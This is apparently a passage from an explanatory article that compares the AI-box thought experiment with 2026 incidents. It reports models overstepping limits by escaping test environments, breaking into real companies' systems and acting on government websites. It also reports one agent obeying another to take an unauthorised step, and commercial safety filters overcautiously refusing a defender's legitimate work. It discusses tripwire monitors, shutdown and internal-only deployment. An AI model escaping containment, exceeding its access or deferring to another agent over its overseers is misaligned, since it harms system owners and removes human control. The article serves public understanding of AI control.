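A person watching a screen would have struggled to keep up. Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events, which is about six a minute, day and night, if they all happened within one weekend. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test after a severe alert unless they can show within thirty minutes that it is a false alarm. At the same rate, the agents would produce about 180 more events in that time.

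Hugging Face kept up by using AI too. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then switched to an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. A keeper who plans to rely on an AI assistant should check beforehand that it will help in an emergency.

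### Other cases in 2026

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a test in which an earlier version of the model was told to try to escape a secured computer. The model succeeded, then publicised its success without being asked. It did not show that it could reach its own weights, the numbers it would need to run independently of the company.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet. The models therefore didn't break out of their test environment. A larger search eventually found four such cases,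 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests, mostly by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

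Anthropic has since built something like the tripwires in Bostrom's book. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. The program blocks the action, ends the task and calls a human. It is a better guard than a person reading along, at least against behaviour it can detect.

### The thought experiment and the record

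No keeper in any of these cases listened to an AI's arguments and decided to let it out. Under Yudkowsky's rules, which count only a voluntary release, the models in July would have lost. The 2026 cases are therefore almost no evidence on whether a superintelligence could talk its way past Person1. They do bear out Yudkowsky's 1998 warning that nobody should count on perfect locks, because the models got out without having to persuade anybody.

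The idea that skill can overcome a handicap in resources holds up well. The models began with almost no access to anything, and they got into the systems of two companies that owned everything they were running on or attacking. But they had plenty of computing time, and OpenAI had more than a thousand agents, whereas Vinge imagined a single prisoner with a lot of time. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time. In July the agents also shared what they found, so one agent's success could let hundreds of others out.

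At OpenAI, several teams shared the responsibility that the thought experiment gives to a single alert keeper, and none of them had the whole picture. The keeper's main advantage in the thought experiment is that he wins by doing nothing. When the AI can open the door itself, this is reversed, and he has to notice what is happening and step in.

The test environment also had more than one channel, and was much less strict than a box with only a text channel to one person. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out to Booth that it was never fully sealed, because the models could use a service for fetching software. Khlaaf used to audit systems for nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. OpenAI had provided the link because the models needed it for their work, which is the same tradeoff Fabulich described.

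An AI can try to escape without wanting to be free. These models looked for a way out because they were stuck on a test. Anthropic similarly attributed the incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview to attempts to finish a user's task by unwanted means, rather than to a hidden goal. This is good news about the models' motives, but a keeper still has to guard an AI that has no interest in freedom, because any sufficiently hard task might give it a reason to leave.

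Motives like these may be easier to change, though. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the surrounding systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. A system that really wanted to escape would probably be harder to discourage.

The persuasion that did occur was between AIs. One agent stopped because it thought its next step would do unauthorised harm, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Robinson and colleagues had found much the same weakness in their experiments, where models often followed advice they could tell was bad. This weakness should worry a laboratory that wants to use one AI to guard another more than the break-in itself.

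OpenAI was also able to shut the research model down once it decided to. It stopped the tests, then deactivated the model and encrypted it. The models had reached the outside world, but they hadn't permanently escaped their owner's control. Release is so dangerous in the thought experiment because that loss of control is permanent.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Most AI models in use today aren't in a box. Companies sell them as agents that browse the web, run programs and send email, and a model that could do none of this would be worth much less to customers.

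By November 2026, people at the leading companies were debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees doubted anyone could safely release their companies' most powerful models. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, others thought the problem was fixable, and others thought training should stop altogether. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

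The July incident supports Anthropic on this point, since OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. In August Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but its staff were using it heavily for coding, for generating data and as an agent, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A model that helps write its own company's software may be closer to the security controls meant to contain it than any customer's copy.

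An internal-only rule keeps the model away from criminals and lets the company shut it down everywhere at once. But the staff still have to supervise it, and they may do this less carefully as it improves. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far and also probably its riskiest. The company compared it to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Because Mythos Preview was so reliable, people at the company gave it more freedom and checked on it less often.

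Before that wider internal use began, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing an early version, its first such review. It later recorded a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, nearly all involving early versions, and admitted that it hadn't known how risky those versions were when it started using them.
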